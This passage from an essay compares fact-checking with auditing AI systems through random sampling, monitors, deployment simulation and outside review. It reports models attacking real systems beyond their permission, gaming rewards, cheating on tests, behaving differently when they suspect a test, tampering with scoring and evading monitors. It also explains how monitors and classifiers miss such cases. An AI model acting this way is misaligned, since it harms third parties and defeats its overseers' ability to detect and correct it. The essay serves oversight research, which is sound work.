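Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that their collection isn't a random sample and that its topics reflect what Full Fact considers worth checking. Politics featured in 71 of the 112 items and health in only ten, but this doesn't show that AI-generated falsehoods are mostly about politics.

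Counts of AI incidents have the same defect. When AISI reported how often models had tried to cheat in its tests, it called the results lower bounds, because its monitor may have missed some attempts. A company that improves its monitor will find more incidents even if its models haven't changed, and may appear to have a worse record than a competitor that monitors very little. Correcting the count requires knowing what share of incidents the monitor misses, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet measure that share with confidence for its own monitor on open-ended real traffic.

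OpenAI's data show how far chosen cases can mislead about ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at a test set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, which the company uses before releases. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on this test, but the rate in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses.

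Williams and colleagues made 13 such comparisons in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the difficult requests correctly predicted the direction of the change in only seven. Difficult requests are still useful for finding out what a model might do under pressure, but they are about as good as chance at predicting whether users will see that behavior more or less often.

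### The rule of three

In a simple random audit, every case has the same chance of being selected. If the auditors find no faults, a short calculation gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible.

If a fraction p of all cases are faulty, the chance of drawing n cases without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an audit finds no fault in n cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, an audit of that size would find at least one fault more than 95% of the time.

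| Reviews without a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 hours |

Random audits can find common faults quickly but may miss rare ones even after much more review. Yang and colleagues found contradicted or unsupported claims in 37% of coding agents' reports. At that rate, a random audit of ten reports would have a 99% chance of including at least one with such a claim. But even after 15,000 hours of review, about a year's work for nine people, a service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to 100 faulty ones every day.

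The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If auditors did no better, 300,000 clean reviews would show only that the fault rate was below about 1 in 14,000. Someone whose only job is to read cases should be more alert than someone trying to dismiss a prompt, but a team would have to plant known faults among the cases to measure the difference.

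An audit that finds faults gives an estimate of the fault rate as well as a limit on it. Six faults in 3,000 cases suggest a rate of 0.2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 0.07% and 0.44%.

AI companies are better placed than fact-checkers to run random audits, because they can log everything their systems produce and sample from it. Nobody has a list of all public claims. A fact-checking organisation could randomly sample one politician's statements from Hansard, but checking 200 of them at a day each would take one person most of a working year. Many would be too vague to check, and the rest would include a lot of true statements that few readers want an article about.

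### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor can look for serious harm that is too rare for a random audit to find, but that rarity also causes problems for the monitor.

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million cases, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a miss rate of 1%, so it flags 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless cases, which adds about 10,000. Reviewers therefore receive roughly 10,100 flagged cases, and only 1% of those are harmful. The same monitor would be far more precise if harm were more common:

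| Harmful cases in 10 million | Harmful cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | about 10,000 | 50% |

A developer who tried this monitor on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases would measure a precision of 99.9%. That figure would be correct for the test set, but it wouldn't predict how reviewers will spend their time. Fact-checkers seldom have this problem, because falsehood isn't rare among the claims they pick. Even at Snopes, fewer than three in ten of the claims checked were true or mostly true.

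The monitor is still useful at a precision of 1%. At three minutes each, the flagged cases take about 500 hours to read, or five hours for every harmful case found. Someone who read cases at random would need about 5,000 hours to find one. The bigger worry is that reviewers may become less attentive after the first hundred false alarms.

Checking what the monitor let through is harder. In this example, it passed about 9.99 million cases, one of which was harmful. Suppose the team audits 3,000 of the passed cases at random and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, fewer than one passed case in 1,000 is harmful, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 harmful cases. So the team can't tell from the audit whether the monitor caught 99 of 100 harmful cases or 99 of 10,000. Even after 300,000 clean reviews, the monitor could still have missed 100 harmful cases, about half of all harmful cases.

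OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Rare events seldom turn up in a random sample, which is a good reason to use all three. An audit can reveal that a monitor misses something common, while simulated attacks can show whether it would catch something that has hardly ever happened.

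The team can also audit some kinds of case more heavily than others. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this for rare failures, by sampling more of the cases in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 100,000 of the passed cases include an irreversible action. If the team reads 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and finds no harm, it can conclude that the monitor missed at most about 100 harmful cases in that group. This would take 150 hours, compared with 15,000 hours to establish the same limit for all the passed cases.

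To correct for this, the team weights each harmful case it finds by the number of cases it represents. One found among 3,000 drawn from a group of 100,000 represents about 33 in that group, while one found among 3,000 drawn from the other 9.89 million represents about 3,300. The team also needs to review some cases from the larger group, because whoever decided which cases were risky may have been wrong. This method combines triage with random audit. The team uses judgements about risk to decide how many cases to draw from each group, then draws them at random.

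### Models that suspect a test

An audit also misleads if a system behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Politicians can skew a fact-checker's figures in the same way, by changing what they say when they expect to be checked, and Nyhan and Reifler may have deliberately caused this with their letters. But politicians don't usually know which of their statements a fact-checker will choose, whereas a model can often distinguish a test from real work.

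AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it classifies a case as a likely test. If it classifies 96% of test runs that way, the measured rate will be 0.04%, which is 25 times too low. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.04% without bringing the estimate closer to 1%.

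That is the worst case, and AISI's finding doesn't establish it. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and can conclude that it is without behaving differently. Anthropic examined its models' internal states during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 it linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much, and the audit results can't be corrected without that information.

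A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested only one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling of those tried in earlier work.

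Tests can also make models look worse than they do in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

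Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but saying what it measured substantially raised or lowered success rates, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain peralice's result, since the extra sentence in that experiment announced a test and also said that it was about behaviour. If so, a developer should worry more about what a model thinks the testers want than about whether it suspects a test.

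Either way, nobody can assume that a test result is an upper or lower limit. The developer has to compare it with a sample of what the model does in real use.

### Sampling real conversations

Drawing finished conversations at random avoids much of the problem, because selection happens only after the model has responded. The model might still treat some conversations as possible tests, but about as often as it usually does. However, users will already have encountered any faults the audit finds.

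OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, the company's method for running a similar audit before a model's release. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and staff take a random sample of them. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI measures the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compares the results with the simulation's forecast.

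The replayed conversations don't seem to look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified about 99% or more of the records from every conventional test as evaluations, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

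GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned such suspicions unprompted. In tests of whether it would scheme against its developers, it referred to an evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases, and in some other tests it never did. A reviewer who looks for suspicion only in what a model writes will therefore underestimate how well the model can recognise a test.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed their final forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across this and earlier releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between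 the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove.

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which gave better forecasts for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation did better where rates had changed a lot, giving the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Those cases matter most, since a developer needs a forecast mainly to learn that something is about to get worse.

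Even a huge sample can miss rare faults. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real responses from GPT-5.4 after its release. By the rule of three, they could rule out anything more common than about 1 in 230,000, but their own threshold was about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would detect a new kind of fault only after it had appeared ten times, and they wanted to be confident of catching as many as ten new kinds at once, so a fault had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one example of behaviour that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for such risks.

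Reading 700,000 responses at three minutes each would take 35,000 hours, so a model grades them instead. Its mistakes matter a great deal when unsafe responses are so rare. OpenAI measured unsafe content about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 sound responses, more than half of that figure would be false alarms. People can help most by checking a random sample of the responses the grader flagged and another of those it passed.

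For some kinds of deception, the grader also depends on the model's written reasoning to reveal what it intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. A falling rate of deception in future audits could therefore mean that models deceive less, or that their reasoning reveals less of what they intend.

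A random sample represents only the cases it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues' main study covered ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may well choose a temporary chat, so the audit could miss some of the conversations in which a bad answer would do the most harm.

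Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools change things in the world. An unreleased model that sent real messages or deleted real files could cause the harm the audit is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original record, the program's files, a database of past responses and read-only versions of online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI still listed deployment simulation among its methods in *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026.

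Outsiders can't sample a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI had recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with its own records of real use. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. When two models were compared on a given kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts correctly indicated which was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use such forecasts to question a company's claims about a common fault, but it would need access to the company's logs to settle the question.

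## Reviewing single outputs or repairing their common cause

Blocking one dangerous command or correcting one wrong answer is the AI counterpart of a fact-checker's verdict. The counterpart of advocacy is changing whatever keeps producing the bad outputs, which need not be the model itself:

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing exercises that a model can pass by cheating | The developer |
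| Permissions | Cutting off internet access during a test | The developer, a customer or an outside tester |
| The monitor's rules | Telling a classifier which destinations for code are public | Whoever runs the monitor |
| Company policy | Making outside testers check that their test systems are sealed | The developer's managers |
| Law | Requiring companies to report serious incidents | Legislators |

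A developer can make most of these changes without outside approval, whereas Full Fact needed two years and the agreement of the House of Commons to change one corrections procedure.

### Copies share faults

When a fact-checker persuades one MP to stop confusing patients with cases, other MPs may still make the same mistake. Copies of an AI model, however, all run on the same weights (the numbers set during training), so a fault in one copy is normally present in the rest. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target.

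Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and 1 in 1,000 contains a certain fault. A team that reads 3,000 answers at random has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and will find three examples on average. Correcting those three helps three of the roughly 10,000 people who get a faulty answer that day. A change in training that only halved the fault's frequency would spare about 5,000 people a day.

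One example doesn't show that a fault recurs. The chance of seeing the fault at least twice in 3,000 answers is about 80%, and the team would have to read about 4,700 to raise that to 95%. But once reviewers understand the first example, they can use software to search for others. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

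### Apollo Research's attacks on a classifier

The automated check in Claude Code shows how a repair can work on a small scale. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real records of coding work to see which the check would allow. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. For example, the classifier now checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public one could be a leak.

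Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The new misses cancel part of the gain. If the classifier had originally missed 120 out of 1,000 unseen attacks, the repaired version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 that the original caught, leaving about 78 misses. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence than the combined figure, because Anthropic could have adjusted the classifier to recognise the attacks it had studied.

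Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. A classifier that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless commands the hardened classifier blocks. Still, the repair seems to have worked against attacks nobody had shown to Anthropic. A reviewer who refused one of the original attacks would have stopped only that one, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved even clearly dangerous commands.

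### Four incidents and a revised explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

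Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators edited what the model could see at points in the record, then restarted it from there. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its actions, weaker evidence should have changed them more than it did.

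Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, two faults that it had already seen in milder forms. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence to justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed solely from what Claude said.

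All the incidents had a common cause outside the models. The same partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. The models' own faults varied more. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task.

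Anthropic has since changed how its models are tested, both outside and inside the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. These organisations should check that the test system is sealed and the challenge is solvable, and state what the model may and may not attack. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. Inside the company, a new monitor blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

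The September assessment also found that a monitor reading records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

But always removing the reasoning would be a poor repair. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's incident, probably only because that model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, might catch both kinds of case, but it would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

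### Looking for the cause in training

Developers train models partly on automatically marked exercises, which they call environments. If a model can get full marks by cheating, training rewards the cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments. It put the flagged ones back into use only after fixing them.

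The repair depended on people judging individual cases well, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. This left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in simulated cyber incidents. This is good evidence that flawed exercises can cause serious misconduct, though it doesn't prove that they caused the incidents in the summer.

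In another experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits than the released model received. In some of these exercises, an obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. An automated grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 6 for the midway version, 4 for the released model and 2 for the version trained on more of these exercises.

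Anthropic had earlier dropped such exercises from Mythos 5. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Safety tests showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks removing them was probably a mistake and that it contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

Fact-checkers can't do experiments like these, because nobody can rerun the Parliament of 2022 to 2024 without Full Fact's campaign. But an AI developer can train two versions of a model from the same starting point and change one thing. The main argument for keeping to single claims is that the effects of advocacy are hard to attribute, and that argument is therefore much weaker for AI.

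Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Classifiers found mild versions in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but the rate didn't rise during training, so training didn't obviously reward such reasoning. Anthropic also doesn't know how closely these mild cases are related to the incident.

### How repairs fail

A repair may teach a model to hide a fault. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments. Legislators may have reacted similarly to Nyhan and Reifler's letters, by making fewer specific claims.

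Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while behaving as before, and the developer might mistake the drop in alarms for better behaviour.

The newer models' results show how hard this is to rule out. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying the situation was fake, which it was. They may have improved greatly, or their behaviour in a simulation may be a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. Anthropic hadn't been measuring biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it is unlikely to have trained the models to do well on that measure, which is one reason to believe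 they improved.

Rare faults may also have no common cause. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations could depend on a combination of instructions that never comes up again, so a month spent studying it would prevent no further harm. Even Anthropic's four incidents were hard to compare, because the models had been trained months apart and with different methods.

Users can also be harmed while a developer looks for causes, so the developer needs to block individual cases at least until a repair is ready. The incident involving Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. The configuration mistake kept causing trouble in the meantime. Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models before it understood why the models had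 behaved as they did.

### Who checks the developer?

The comparison with fact-checking is weakest on who makes the repair. Fact-checkers are outsiders who can only persuade, whereas a developer can change its own system. But the developer also decides whether a change is needed and whether it has worked, and it has commercial reasons to prefer some answers to those questions, as the choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 illustrates.

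The first explanation of the incidents was the more comfortable one for Anthropic. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The correction came largely from Anthropic's own further research, so self-correction is possible. But an outsider with only the public account could hardly have done that research.

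Fact-checkers put some pressure on AI companies. Full Fact's *Fighting misinformation*, a fundraising page, lists chatbots alongside politicians and journalists as sources of the claims it checks, and says the charity pushes big technology companies to take their responsibilities to users seriously. Full Fact can show that a chatbot's answer is wrong, and its complaint about Alexa apparently led to a repair. But it can't inspect the training or the logs to find out why the answer was wrong or how many other people received it.

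In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

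A fact-checker might call this claim probably true but poorly supported. The distinction matters because limited abilities won't keep the risk low once models become more capable.

The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments, and those changes did not affect their conclusions. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weaker position than Full Fact, which can criticise a minister without the minister's permission.

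Outside review has had practical effects. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version as METR's revised review anticipated, much as Full Fact gets a newspaper to change an article. Anthropic also found its fourth incident, which its own search had missed, while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had engaged to investigate the others. METR had not yet reported anything.

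Giving reviewers wider access doesn't necessarily let readers check the result. METR drew on extensive private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. From a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, which is a kind of trust that fact-checkers try to make unnecessary by linking to their sources.

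Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has close ties to the people it reviews. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Staff also move between Anthropic and METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR, arguing that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety.

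The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei has compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and banks can't dismiss them. The objection about independence is serious too, although METR's criticisms show that its ties haven't kept it from disagreeing in public. Someone who recently worked on a company's safety team may also know better than a stranger which records to ask for.

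### Duties to report incidents

Legislators can give outsiders rights to information, and companies can't withdraw those rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

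The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic reported no injuries from its four incidents and found no attempt at concealment, so the law probably didn't require a report on them.

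Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice also calls for a root-cause analysis.

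Reporting helps with repair because one company's incident can alert another. After OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from one of its tests, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own first three incidents, and then urged other developers to look too. An authority that receives reports from several companies might also notice that incidents each company had taken for one-offs share a mechanism.

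These duties can't reveal incidents a company hasn't noticed. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that discovered a January incident in August could report it seven months after it happened and still comply. Random audits and independent searches of the logs would shorten that delay more than a tighter deadline would.

### When to move from review to repair

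Reviewers could move a case from individual review to repair of the underlying cause if the fault recurs, the cases share a mechanism, and someone can change that mechanism.

To establish recurrence, reviewers should look for the fault in separate conversations or runs, because one incident can set off hundreds of alerts. The best evidence of a shared mechanism is an experiment in which changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour. A resemblance between cases is not enough. The third test is who controls the cause. A customer can't retrain a model but may be able to take away an agent's password, while a fact-checker can only ask the developer to act.

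| Case | Recurs? | Shared mechanism? | Who can change it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with the internet left on | Yes | Yes, the same configuration mistake | Anthropic and its partner | Repair immediately |
| Biased reasoning | Yes, in several models | Only partly understood | Anthropic | Block single cases while testing repairs |
| Waiting-list error | Yes, more than 50 times | Yes, a confusing statistic | Health officials and ministers | Campaign, but keep correcting |
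| A strange answer that nobody can reproduce | Not so far | Unknown | Unknown | Correct it and keep a record |

Severity should sometimes override the first test. If an agent deletes a hospital's live database once, nobody should wait for a second case before removing its permission to delete. Changing permissions is usually quick and easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than retraining a model that millions of people use.

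A repair also needs to be retested on cases that nobody used to design it, as in Apollo's second set of attacks. Reviewers should check separately whether the fault has become rarer and whether new ones have appeared, since an overall miss rate can hide new faults. They should then keep randomly sampling cases of the repaired kind, with people reading the model's actions as well as its account of them. If the fault returns, reviewers have to resume checking single outputs while the developer looks for a better repair.
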